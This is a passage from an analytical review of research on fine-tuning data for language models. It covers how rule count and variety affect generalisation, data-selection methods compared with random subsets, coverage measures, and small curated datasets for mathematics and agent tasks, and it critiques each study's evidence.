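Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples of each rule. Accuracy rose steeply above that, and models trained on 1,000 or more rules always succeeded, even with a handful of examples per rule. Zhang and colleagues put the jump at about 400 rules in one place and 500 in another, so the exact figure is uncertain. They used a million examples throughout, so the threshold might be different with a smaller or larger dataset.

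A plausible explanation is that a model can memorise a separate procedure for each of 100 rules, but with thousands of rules it's easier to learn the one procedure they share. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a similar change from memorising to generalising in other artificial settings, including linear regression, as the number of training tasks grows.

In a second version of the task, 10% to 50% of the inputs did not contain the string to be replaced, and the model had to return them unchanged. The models again needed about 400 rules before they could apply new ones, and the share of unchanged inputs made little difference. With fewer rules, they copied every input. Such a model would score 50% on a test in which half the inputs need no change, even though it can't apply any new rules. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the two kinds of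 input separately.

The variety of the inputs matters too. In another experiment, the researchers controlled how many times the string to be replaced occurred in each training input, then tested new rules on inputs where it occurred 1 to 20 times.

| Occurrences in each training input | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
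| 15 | 0% | 0% | 59% | 84% |
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

Training on 1,000 rules with varied inputs gave better results than training on 2,000 rules with uniform inputs. But varied inputs didn't help at all when there were only 200 rules. The number of rules a model needs therefore depends on the rest of the data, even in a task this simple.

### Narrow rules and uneven frequencies

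A dataset can contain thousands of rules that are all alike. To test the effect of this similarity, Zhang and colleagues restricted the strings in the rules to one of three patterns: each letter repeated (*aaabbbccc*), a short sequence repeated (*abcabc*), or a sequence alternating with its mirror image (*abccbaabc*). More repetitions made the rules narrower. The researchers trained models on rules with many repetitions and tested them on rules with few.

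Models trained on only one pattern could apply new rules that were equally repetitive, but scored zero on less repetitive ones. Combining the first two patterns didn't help. Zhang and colleagues describe how models trained on all three learned to apply less repetitive rules, and even unrestricted ones, but needed more rules than before. They failed completely with 500 rules but reached high accuracy with 5,000. It is unclear why the third pattern made such a difference.

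*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) also separates the range of tasks from their number. Each task is a linear function, represented by a point on a sphere, and the training tasks come from a cap around one pole. Models learned to solve tasks near the opposite pole only once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre, covering more than half the sphere. Adding more tasks from a small cap would presumably not have been enough.

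Real datasets are also uneven, and may contain thousands of requests for summaries but only a few for sonnets. Zhang and colleagues imitated this by giving some rules many more examples than others, while keeping the total at a million. With 10,000 rules or more, the imbalance hardly mattered. With 1,000 rules, accuracy on new rules fell sharply once the distribution became too uneven.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that rules with less than 0.1% of the examples contribute little to learning, which leaves the model with fewer than 500 usable rules. But 0.1% of a million examples is 1,000, and their models learned well from 100,000 rules with about ten examples each, so rarity alone can't be the reason. It seems more likely that the common rules made up so much of the data that a model could do well in training by memorising them, though nobody has tested this.

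### Pretrained models and code

Most pretrained models can already replace one string with another, so the researchers made the task harder for Llama-2 7B. The model had to shift each letter of a new word along the alphabet, then put the result in place of a word in a sentence. For example, with a shift of one, replacing "cat" with "dog" turns "The cat slept" into "The eph slept". The training set had 40,000 examples. When these covered few different instructions, the model again succeeded only when there was nothing to replace, and it improved as the number of instructions grew. So the pretrained model still needed varied instructions, at least on this unusual task.

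Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained Mistral 7B on 50,000 algebra examples. Each instruction was an identity, such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), which the model had to apply inside a longer expression. Training on more identities improved the model's results on new ones. They also tried to train a specialist model that could apply a few chosen identities to more complex expressions than those in its training data. It did best when some of its training examples used other identities, but too many such examples lowered its accuracy.

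Code generation showed the same pattern. The researchers began with 20,000 programming examples from the OSS-Instruct dataset and replaced some with general instructions from Alpaca. They measured the share of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP and extended versions of both.

| General examples out of 20,000 | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeQwen 7B |
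|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| 3,000 | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| 4,000 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 5,000 | 64.5% | 66.9% |

Both models did best with 2,000 general examples. Their results for 4,000 are identical on all four benchmarks, so one set is probably a copying error. A model can, surprisingly, get better at programming with fewer programming examples, but the gains are small. DeepSeek-Coder's best score on HumanEval amounts to ten more correct answers out of 164, while its score on MBPP fell slightly. CodeQwen improved on both. Each column compares every mixture with the same coding-only model, so if that model happened to turn out badly, all the mixtures would look better than they are.

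The experiment doesn't show that variety caused the improvement, either. Alpaca's examples might have helped because they contain ordinary English instructions. A better test would compare 2,000 varied general examples with 2,000 examples of a single task outside programming.

In *ONLY-IF*, Zhang and colleagues point out that the best DeepSeek-Coder mixture in the table, with 20,000 examples, did better than a model trained on 75,000 programming examples, which scored 66.4%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the difference is less than one percentage point and the researchers trained all the model's weights in the larger runs but only an adapter in the smaller ones. In a fairer comparison, with the total kept at 75,000, replacing 2,500 programming examples with equal numbers of general instructions and reasoning problems raised the score to 68.4%, but replacing 15,000 lowered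 it to 65.9%.

To study general-purpose assistants, the researchers trained Mistral 7B on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, programming and logic problems. Increasing the data from 20,000 examples to 80,000 raised the average benchmark score from 39.1 to 41.7. Replacing half of the original 20,000 examples with examples from the broader OpenOrca dataset raised the average more, from 39.1 to 44.9. Most of this gain came from instruction following, which rose from 25.3 to 43.9, while the average on the other benchmarks rose by less than two points. With 80,000 examples, replacing a quarter of them with OpenOrca still improved instruction following, but the average on the other benchmarks fell slightly, from 51.6 to 51.2. The broader data mostly improved a skill that UltraInteract covered poorly, so these results are better evidence that coverage matters than that variety helps in general.

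### Tests with natural instructions

Adding instructions also helps with ordinary language tasks, but without a sharp threshold. Wang and colleagues found in experiments with Super-NaturalInstructions that performance on new tasks rose by about the same amount each time the number of training tasks doubled. Adding more examples of each task stopped helping after 64. T5-large scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, almost the same as the 48.4 scored by a model about four times its size after training on 128 tasks.

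*OPT-IML* (2022) reports a similar result for training sets of 16 to 1,024 tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, performance improved on tasks left out of training but stayed the same on tasks already well represented in it. A developer who knows exactly what a model will be used for therefore has less reason to add variety.

It makes sense that the rise is sharp for string rules and gradual for natural tasks. All the string rules share a single procedure, which a model either learns or doesn't. Natural tasks need many different abilities, and each new training task probably helps with only some of them. Pretrained models also start with some of these abilities. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, even models fine-tuned only on poems could follow other instructions, so the minimum of 300 rules doesn't apply to pretrained models. The upper figure of 1,000 rules doesn't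 support LIMA's choice of 1,000 examples either, because the string models had no pretraining and needed a million examples.

Narrow training can nevertheless make a pretrained model worse at following instructions. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts that always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then changed the names in the prompt, for example by telling the model to write 1 for up. Early in training, the models usually answered with the new names, but they soon stopped.

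The fully trained Qwen model solved 98% of the puzzles with the original names and none with the new ones. But it had kept its skill at the puzzle. When the prompt asked for numbers but the game accepted only the original words, it succeeded 93% of the time, because it ignored the prompt and wrote the words.

Lin and colleagues then gave the moves random names in every training example and explained the names in the prompt. The Qwen model now solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar names, and 91% with the original ones. They chose which version of each model to report partly by its scores on these tests, so the figures are somewhat optimistic, but the improvement is far too large for this selection to explain.

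This is the closest natural-language counterpart to the string experiments, because only the wording of the prompt changed. But varied prompts may have helped for a different reason. The string models had to learn to read instructions from scratch, whereas Qwen already could and needed varied prompts to keep that ability. The benefit was also limited to the part of the task that varied in training. On the hardest puzzles, which had a larger grid and two boxes, Qwen's success rate fell from 19% to 9% when it trained with random names.

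*DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested variety in a more practical setting by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to use software tools. Training on 12,000 examples with tools from four specialist domains gave better results on unfamiliar benchmarks than training on 48,000 examples with only web search and browsing tools. However, the larger dataset contained only research questions, while several of the benchmarks involved finance or medicine, so better data coverage could explain much of the difference.

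In a more informative comparison, Chen and colleagues expanded a set of 12,000 finance examples to 48,000 in two ways. New combinations of the same finance tools brought limited gains that soon levelled off, while adding tools from other domains brought larger gains that lasted longer. This resembles the result with narrow string rules, where training on many rules of one kind did not prepare a model for other kinds.

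Evidence from reinforcement learning is similar. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) trained models to obey constraints such as a limit on the number of lowercase words, and found that a larger and more varied set of constraints helped the models obey new ones.

Adding distinct examples does not always help, though. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the number of training updates fixed and varied the number of distinct reasoning examples. Both Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B did better with more passes over fewer examples. The additional examples may have been too similar to the others to teach the models much, or the models may have needed repetition to learn from long solutions.

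No study has found a minimum number of natural instructions sufficient for a general assistant, and it is hard to say what would count as a separate instruction. Two string rules are either identical or different, but "How do I poach an egg?" and "How do I boil an egg?" could be two instructions or two inputs for the same one. How they are counted changes how varied a dataset appears. Li and colleagues, for example, measured the variety of natural datasets separately by meaning, by tags and by individual tokens.

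## Choosing a subset: difficult, random or representative examples

Building LIMA's dataset took a lot of manual work. Other researchers soon tried to automate the selection by scoring every example in a large dataset and training only on the highest-scoring ones.

*AlpaGasus* (2023) used ChatGPT to rate the quality of each of Alpaca's 52,000 examples and kept the 9,000 or so with the highest ratings for training. Models trained on these did better on four sets of test prompts than models trained on all 52,000 or on a random 9,000.

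In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) measured the diversity and complexity of datasets by labelling requests with about 6,600 different tags for their subject and purpose. A request to rescale a soup recipe and put the quantities in a table might get tags for cooking, arithmetic and formatting. The variety of tags in a dataset measures its diversity, and the average number of tags per request measures its complexity (see the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, 2023). Models trained on 6,000 examples chosen for diversity and complexity outperformed open models trained on considerably more data.

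*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced DEITA, which combines all three criteria. It scores examples for complexity and quality, then builds the subset, skipping examples too similar to those already chosen. DEITA models trained on 6,000 examples matched or beat open assistants trained on more than ten times as many.

A subset that beats the full dataset is only weak evidence that the scoring method works, though. Jha and colleagues had found that 1,000 random examples could do as well on benchmarks as 56,200, so a smaller dataset may do well however its makers choose it. A random subset of the same size is a fairer comparison.

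### Random subsets as a baseline

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, made this comparison on two large pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has about a million examples from 16 sources, and WildChat supplied 440,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. They tested six methods that need no stronger model to do the scoring:

- *LESS* selects examples that would change the model's weights in much the same way as a reference set.
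- *IFD*, or instruction-following difficulty, selects examples whose response remains hard to predict even with the instruction.
- *SelectIT* has the model rate each example and discounts uncertain ratings.
- *Cross-entropy* selects examples with the highest total loss.
- *DiverseEvol* repeatedly adds the examples least like those already in the subset.
- *ZIP* selects examples that make the subset hard to compress, which keeps repetition low.

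Each method chose 10,000 examples, and Xia and colleagues also drew five random subsets of that size. The table shows average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following.

| Model and pool | Five random subsets | LESS | IFD | SelectIT | Cross-entropy | DiverseEvol | ZIP | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 57.0–59.3 | 55.5 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 59.7 |
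| Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | 51.6–54.0 | 50.8 | 48.7 | 51.8 | 47.6 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 58.5–59.6 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 60.5 | 61.7 |
| Llama3-8B, WildChat | 52.8–54.4 | 53.5 | 53.1 | 51.2 | 54.1 | 52.1 | 54.6 | 54.6 |

No method reliably beat random choice. Five of these 24 results beat all five random subsets, but about four (one in six) would do so by chance if the methods were only as good as random choice. Ten results fell below all five random subsets, so several of the methods were probably worse than random.

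Xia and colleagues also ran significance tests, and no method was significantly better. But those tests pooled scores from different benchmarks, which ranged from about 35% to 83% for Qwen2-7B, so a steady gain of two points would have been hard to detect. The spread between random subsets is more informative. It reached 2.4 points, so a method can beat a single random subset by a point or two through luck alone.

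DiverseEvol and ZIP, the two methods based on diversity, generally did better than the four based on quality. To test whether diversity was the reason, Xia and colleagues divided OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and applied the quality scores within each cluster. Six of the eight averages rose, one by almost five points, but all eight stayed below the average random subset.

Xia and colleagues concluded from this that diversity matters more than quality, but their evidence shows only that these scores are poor measures of quality. Selecting by IFD, for example, produced a set of OpenHermes instructions that averaged 42 tokens, and selecting by cross-entropy produced long responses to simple instructions.

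Selecting by length worked better. When Xia and colleagues chose the longest examples within each cluster, Llama3-8B scored 56.2 with data from OpenHermes and 55.5 with data from WildChat, above every random subset. Qwen2-7B did not benefit. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, had already found that training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses gave better results than training on 1,000 chosen at random, for quality or from different clusters. GPT-4 was the judge, and its preference for detail strongly affected the results. In 33 of the 50 wins over the full-data model that Shen examined, both answers met the request about equally well, but the winner was more detailed.

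The longest-response subset also had rather uniform prompts, since about 70% of its instructions used the verbs "write", "generate", "create" or "compose". Selecting examples from different clusters did slightly worse than random selection at this size. Prompt diversity is evidently not enough to win such comparisons, and a narrower dataset can win them if its responses have the form the judge scores highly.

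### Selection on smaller datasets

Methods designed for small datasets may not suit pools of a million examples. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested AlpaGasus, DEITA, the IFD-based Cherry and choosing the longest responses on four datasets of 15,000 to 196,000 examples. On AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers and corrects for length, only DEITA beat random subsets in every configuration. Cherry was the best method for choosing 5,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly and the worst for choosing 10,000.

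The choice of test mattered just as much. Random subsets came last on MMLU but were competitive on a wider set of multiple-choice tests. Results on AlpacaEval and IFEval hardly correlated, although both are supposed to measure instruction following. Training on the full dataset worked better than any selection method on LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction.

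Selection can also cost more than it saves. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that running DEITA on Alpaca costs $33.80 in rented computing, while training on the whole dataset costs $15.60. That comparison assumes a single training run, and a developer who trains many models on the same subset would spread the selection cost across them.

Diddee and Ippolito also drew random subsets from the examples that none of the methods had selected, and these usually gave the worst results. The methods apparently find useful examples, but an ordinary random subset of a reasonable dataset already contains plenty of them.

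### What happens as the pool grows

A larger pool contains more good examples, so a sound selection method should find a better subset in it. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, checked this by selecting 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and then from the full pool of 5.8 million. They selected a separate subset for each of seven tests and trained Llama-2 7B on each subset. The table shows the average scores.

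| Selection method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| Similarity, GTR embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Similarity, NV-Embed embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |

Only RDS+ and one of the two embedding methods improved. The difficulty scores plausibly did worse because 10,000 examples are the top 5% of a pool of 200,000 but the top 0.2% of a pool of 5.8 million. The examples with the most extreme perplexity in a huge pool are likely to include garbled text and other oddities, so a flaw in a score does more damage as the pool grows.

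RDS+ selects examples for their similarity to sample queries, not for their difficulty. It needs tens to hundreds of these queries, which should resemble those the model will face. It represents each query and each example in the pool by a weighted average of the model's internal states. It then goes through the queries in turn, each time adding the most similar example from the pool. A larger pool is likely to contain closer matches, and the score on school mathematics (GSM8K) rose from 20.9 to 33.9.

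The comparison with random selection is uneven because RDS+ used sample questions from the same source as the tests, and random selection did not. To see how much this mattered, Ivison and colleagues used different sets of queries to select 326,000 examples for all seven tests at once. With queries similar to the tests, RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for a balanced random subset. With queries from Arena Hard, a collection of demanding user requests, it still averaged 50.4.

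That result did not hold for the pool behind Tülu 3, a later open assistant. When Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 examples from it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, the model scored 76.1 if RDS+ used queries similar to the tests and 67.3 if it used queries from Arena Hard. Models trained on random subsets scored about 74.7. The method's success therefore depends on the queries, and a developer who doesn't know what users will ask can do worse with it than by choosing at random.

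RDS+ also has to run the model over the whole pool. Ivison and colleagues estimate that this extra computation is worthwhile only when a developer selects about 326,000 examples or more. Most earlier studies selected around 10,000, and at that size it would have been better to use the same computation to train on a larger random subset.

### Measuring how well a subset represents the pool

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) argue in *Rethinking Data Selection* that random subsets do so well because they cover the data better than difficult examples do. A random subset represents every part of the dataset, while the most difficult examples may all come from a few parts of it.

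They tested five measures of difficulty:

- *Perplexity* is high if the model finds the response surprising.
- *Confidence* is the probability the model gives the response, averaged over several passes of training. Low confidence counts as difficult.
- *Variability* is how much that probability changes between passes.
- *Variance of gradients* is how unstable the effect of the prompt's words on the model's output is during training.
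- *Pointwise V-usable information* is how much the prompt helps a model predict the response. Measuring it requires training one model with the prompts and another with blanks in their place.

All except perplexity require training on the full dataset first, which is the expense that selection is meant to avoid.

Pandia and colleagues used the scores to select between 1% and 75% of three multiple-choice datasets about social situations, common sense and short stories, then trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the subsets. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best. Variance of gradients was the best difficulty score on average, but the best score differed between datasets, so a developer would not know in advance which one to use.

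To measure coverage, they took the model's internal state at the end of each training example and grouped similar states into clusters. They then compared P, the clusters' shares of the full dataset, with Q, their shares of the subset, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

M is the average of the two distributions. Comparing each distribution with M, rather than with the other, keeps the result finite when the subset has no examples from a cluster.

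Suppose a cookery dataset has four clusters: baking (40% of examples), dinners (30%), substitutions (20%) and allergies (10%). If substitutions and allergies are hardest for the model, a subset of difficult examples might split evenly between them, with shares of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The average distribution M is then 0.2, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.3. The Kullback–Leibler divergences of the full dataset and the subset from M are about 0.26 and 0.43. Half their sum, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is about 0.35 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 for a subset with the original proportions, and its maximum, for distributions with no overlap, is about 0.69.

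The measure depends on the number of clusters, so Pandia and colleagues averaged it over many clusterings. Random subsets always had the lowest average divergence, as expected, because a random sample has roughly the same proportions as the dataset it comes from. Lower divergence was also associated with higher accuracy, with rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90 across the six combinations of model and dataset.

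These correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage because they combine subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the data can't have a divergence above about 0.10, whichever examples it leaves out, while a subset with 1% can reach 0.67. Larger subsets also tend to give higher accuracy because they contain more examples. Some correlation would therefore appear even if coverage had no effect. Comparing only subsets of equal size would be a better test. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation.

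### One example from each cluster

They also tried selecting for coverage directly. To choose 1,000 examples, they divided the dataset into 1,000 clusters and picked one example at random from each. A small cluster therefore contributes as much as a large one, so this doesn't quite minimise the divergence. In the cookery dataset, taking equal numbers from the four clusters would give a divergence of about 0.03.

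On the three multiple-choice datasets, this method did about as well as random choice and performed more consistently than variance of gradients. With 25% of the data, it nearly matched the accuracy reached by training on the full dataset. Pandia and colleagues think the near tie with random choice supports their explanation, because random subsets of a fairly uniform dataset already cover it well.

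Another of their experiments suggests that coverage is only part of the explanation. When they picked the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead of a random one, accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell for small subsets. Those subsets also included every cluster, so poor coverage can't explain the drop. Difficult examples may be less useful in themselves, perhaps because some have wrong answers.

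The Tülu 3 training mixture, which spans many domains, was a harder test of random selection. Pandia and colleagues reduced it to 50,000 examples and trained OLMo 2 7B on subsets. They tested the models on MMLU, BBH (a set of difficult reasoning problems) and the coding benchmark HumanEval (scored by pass@10).

| Share selected | MMLU, random | MMLU, one per cluster | BBH, random | BBH, one per cluster | HumanEval, random | HumanEval, one per cluster |
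|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.9 | 61.6 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 61.2 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 36.5 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 61.6 | 62.7 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| 15% | 61.9 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| 25% | 61.7 | 62.6 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |
| All 50,000 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

*Rethinking Data Selection* claims in its abstract that the coverage method outperformed all others on Tülu 3, but the method had the best score in 10 of the 15 combinations of test and subset size, including comparisons with the difficulty scores. It consistently beat random choice on MMLU, but by at most 1.4 points. On HumanEval, random choice was clearly better at 5% and slightly better at 1%. The random subsets' HumanEval scores went from 36.5 to 31.1 and back to 36.4 as the amount of data grew, so differences of three or four points on that test could easily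 be noise. Both methods scored well below the 45.9 reached on HumanEval with the full data, so good coverage did not make up for having fewer examples.

Coverage mattered most in the smallest subsets. Training on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity gave a BBH score of 11.5, and the 500 with the highest variability gave 7.5, compared with 47.4 for a random 500. With 2,500 examples, both difficulty-based methods scored near 50. Selecting by difficulty alone is therefore riskiest for a developer who can use only a few hundred examples.

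These results are limited evidence about general assistants. In the three main datasets, the first token alone determined whether the model's answer counted as correct, so the tests were close to classification with a fixed set of labels. That similarity also weakens Pandia and colleagues' suggestion that coverage matters because fine-tuning a language model differs from classification. None of their tests measured whether people would like the model's answers.

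A more basic limit is that the divergence compares a subset with its pool, and the pool may be unsuitable. Most of the 5.8 million examples in Ivison and colleagues' pool came from two sources. A random subset of 326,000, with nearly the same proportions, averaged 44.5. Drawing equally from every source raised the average to 47.5, even though that subset was less representative of the pool. Coverage helps if the subset represents what users will ask, and a pool's proportions may only reflect which data was easiest to collect.

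### Combining a score with a limit on similarity

Selecting for coverage can be combined with scoring examples, provided the score measures something more useful than difficulty. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* scores an example by how much it helps the model with related tasks when it appears in the prompt. For each candidate, the method finds 32 similar instructions, divides them into five groups and takes the most complex instruction from each. It then measures how much easier the known responses to these five instructions are for the model to predict when the candidate is in the prompt, giving more weight to instructions less similar to the candidate.

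An example about halving a cake recipe would score well if it helped predict how to scale up a soup. The method goes through the examples from highest to lowest score and skips any whose cosine similarity to an example already in the subset is 0.9 or more (1 would mean that their embeddings point in the same direction).

Difficult examples were not especially helpful by this measure. In Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, 10% of the most difficult tenth of examples were also in the most helpful tenth, which is the overlap expected by chance. In a second dataset, WizardLM, the overlap was 14%.

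Llama 3.1 8B trained on 10% of the Alpaca-GPT4 examples beat a version trained on the full dataset, with wins exceeding losses by 21.5% of the prompts. Without the limit on similarity, this margin fell to 15.5%. On WizardLM, it fell only from 16.9% to 15.4%. On both datasets, Mistral 7B also did better with the limit. Selecting examples by score therefore accounted for most of the gain, and avoiding near-duplicates increased it.

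These comparisons lack a random subset, so they don't show that the score works better than random choice. An experiment on medical data, which selected 30% of the training examples, did include a random subset. Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.0% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after training on the selected examples, compared with 29.5% after training on random ones and 44.2% after training on the full dataset. The selected examples beat the random ones on all three medical benchmarks with both models. This is the clearest win over random choice among these studies, but each benchmark has only one result from a random subset, and Xia and colleagues showed how much such results can vary.

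On IFEval, training on the full dataset gave better results than every selection method for both models and both training sets. Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.8 when trained on all of Alpaca-GPT4 and 42.4 when trained on the selected tenth. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* attributes the difference to the full dataset's broader coverage. But each model trained for three passes over its data, so the full-data model also had about ten times as many parameter updates, and the experiment can't separate the effect of broader coverage from that of more updates.

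## Small curated datasets for reasoning and agent tasks

LIMA was weak at mathematics. But by 2025 open models had been pretrained on much more of it, and several teams tried LIMA's approach on competition problems and long software tasks. They reported strong results with 78 to 1,000 examples, in two cases better than with datasets over a hundred times larger.

All the scores are dated. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that they also depend on the prompt, the sampling method and the stopping rule. Only comparisons within one study are therefore informative.

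### Mathematics with 800 or 1,000 solutions

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 800 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. They extend LIMA's hypothesis to reasoning. They argue that if a model learned the necessary mathematics in pretraining, a few good demonstrations of how to work through a problem are enough to bring out the ability.

The team began with tens of millions of problems and dropped those that a small mathematics model could solve within four attempts. A stronger model then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and the team kept the 2,125 that the model solved only one to three times. Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote the solutions.

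Ye and colleagues read through solutions to decide what made a good one, then used a formula to select them. Length counted for 30% of a solution's score. The rest depended on how often it used words for checking, such as "verify" (20%), tentative words such as "perhaps" (25%) and connectives such as "therefore" (25%). They built the dataset from the 800 problems whose best solutions scored highest.

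For comparison, the team trained models from the same starting point on two larger datasets. AIME24 contains the 30 questions from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, and MATH500 contains easier competition problems.

| Training data | AIME24 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath (100,000 examples) | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
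| OpenThoughts (114,000) | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO (800) | 63.3% | 95.6% | 78.1% |

LIMO and NuminaMath differ in solution style as well as size. NuminaMath's solutions are ordinary step-by-step working, while LIMO's come from models that explore several approaches and check their work. OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison because DeepSeek-R1 generated its solutions, although it also covers science, code and puzzles.

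Two smaller experiments support the selection rules. In the first, models trained on higher-scoring solutions to the same 500 problems performed better. In the second, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions, and a model trained on 500 past AIME problems reached 51.5% on AIME24, 16 points higher than one trained on 500 easy problems. Some of that gain could come from the training problems' resemblance to the test, but the same model also scored 91.2% on MATH500.

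A third experiment fits the title "less is more" poorly. AIME24 accuracy was 57.5% with 400 examples, 63.3% with 800 and 69.6% with 2,000. Ye and colleagues describe a plateau after 800, but the next 1,200 examples added 6.3 points, although the team's formula had ranked them lower.

The s1 project fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality, each with a *reasoning trace*, the written working that leads to an answer. Its developers also controlled how long the model worked on a question, by cutting its reasoning short or by adding "Wait" when it tried to finish. Adding "Wait" often led the model to find and correct a mistake. simplescaling, the group behind s1, reported that the model scored 56.7% on AIME24, against 40.0% for OpenAI's o1-preview. That comparison is weak evidence about the data, because o1-preview is a different model whose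 training data OpenAI has not disclosed.

The successor, s1.1, kept the same questions but took its traces from DeepSeek-R1. The score on AIME24 didn't change, but on the first of the two 2025 AIME papers it rose from 26.7% to 60.0%, or from four of 15 questions to nine. The size of the gain is uncertain with so few questions, but the result suggests that the source of the solutions can matter a great deal even when the questions stay the same.

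### Agent tasks with 78 trajectories

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer examples to train an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools. The researchers collected 60 requests from developers and researchers, then had GPT-5 write several thousand more based on code changes on GitHub and kept 18 of those requests. Four doctoral students worked through all 78 with GPT-5, repeating each task until it succeeded. Each training example, or *trajectory*, records the whole process, including the model's reasoning, tool use, the results and the student's comments.

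These examples average 42,400 tokens, so the dataset holds about 3.3 million tokens, more than four times as many as LIMA's 1,000 examples. The number of examples therefore understates the amount of training data.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, and tested it on AgencyBench, a set of ten programming and research tasks. The score averages three measures: how much of a request the first attempt fulfils, how often the model succeeds within three rounds, and how many of those rounds it leaves unused.

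| Training data for GLM-4.5 | Examples | AgencyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1% |
| CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2% |
| AFM web agent data | 7,610 | 36.7% |
| AFM code agent data | 10,000 | 47.8% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |

LIMI scores 25.7 percentage points higher than the model trained on 10,000 examples, a relative gain of about 54%, which the paper's text mistakenly gives as "53.7 percentage point". But training on the 260 CC-Bench examples made the model worse, so a small number of trajectories is not an advantage in itself.

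LIMI's training data also matched the test unusually closely. Its trajectories came from SII CLI, the command-line environment also used to test the models on AgencyBench, and covered the same two kinds of work as the benchmark. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their requests with a five-part project to build the board game Gomoku, from a basic board to an advanced computer opponent, and one of AgencyBench's ten tasks is to build the same thing. If that illustration comes from the training set, the model was trained on at least one of the test tasks.

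On other benchmarks of coding and tool use, the gains were small. Without SII CLI, LIMI averaged 50.0% and GLM-4.5 averaged 48.7%. With it, Xiao and colleagues report a much wider lead of 57.2% to 43.0%, but those averages include AgencyBench, and the individual scores they list for LIMI average only 54.0%. When AgencyBench is excluded, the averages with SII CLI are 45.6% for LIMI and 42.1% for GLM-4.5. GLM-4.5 did worse on these benchmarks inside SII CLI than outside it, so part of what LIMI learned from the 78 trajectories was probably how to work in that environment.

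### What the starting models had already learned

Ye and colleagues call Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct their base model, but it was already a finished assistant that could solve 79.4% of MATH500. GLM-4.5's developers had gone further and trained it for reasoning, coding and agent tasks, and Xiao and colleagues cite a 90.6% success rate at calling tools. All three projects therefore measured what a few examples add after extensive post-training, whereas LIMA started from a model that had only been pretrained.

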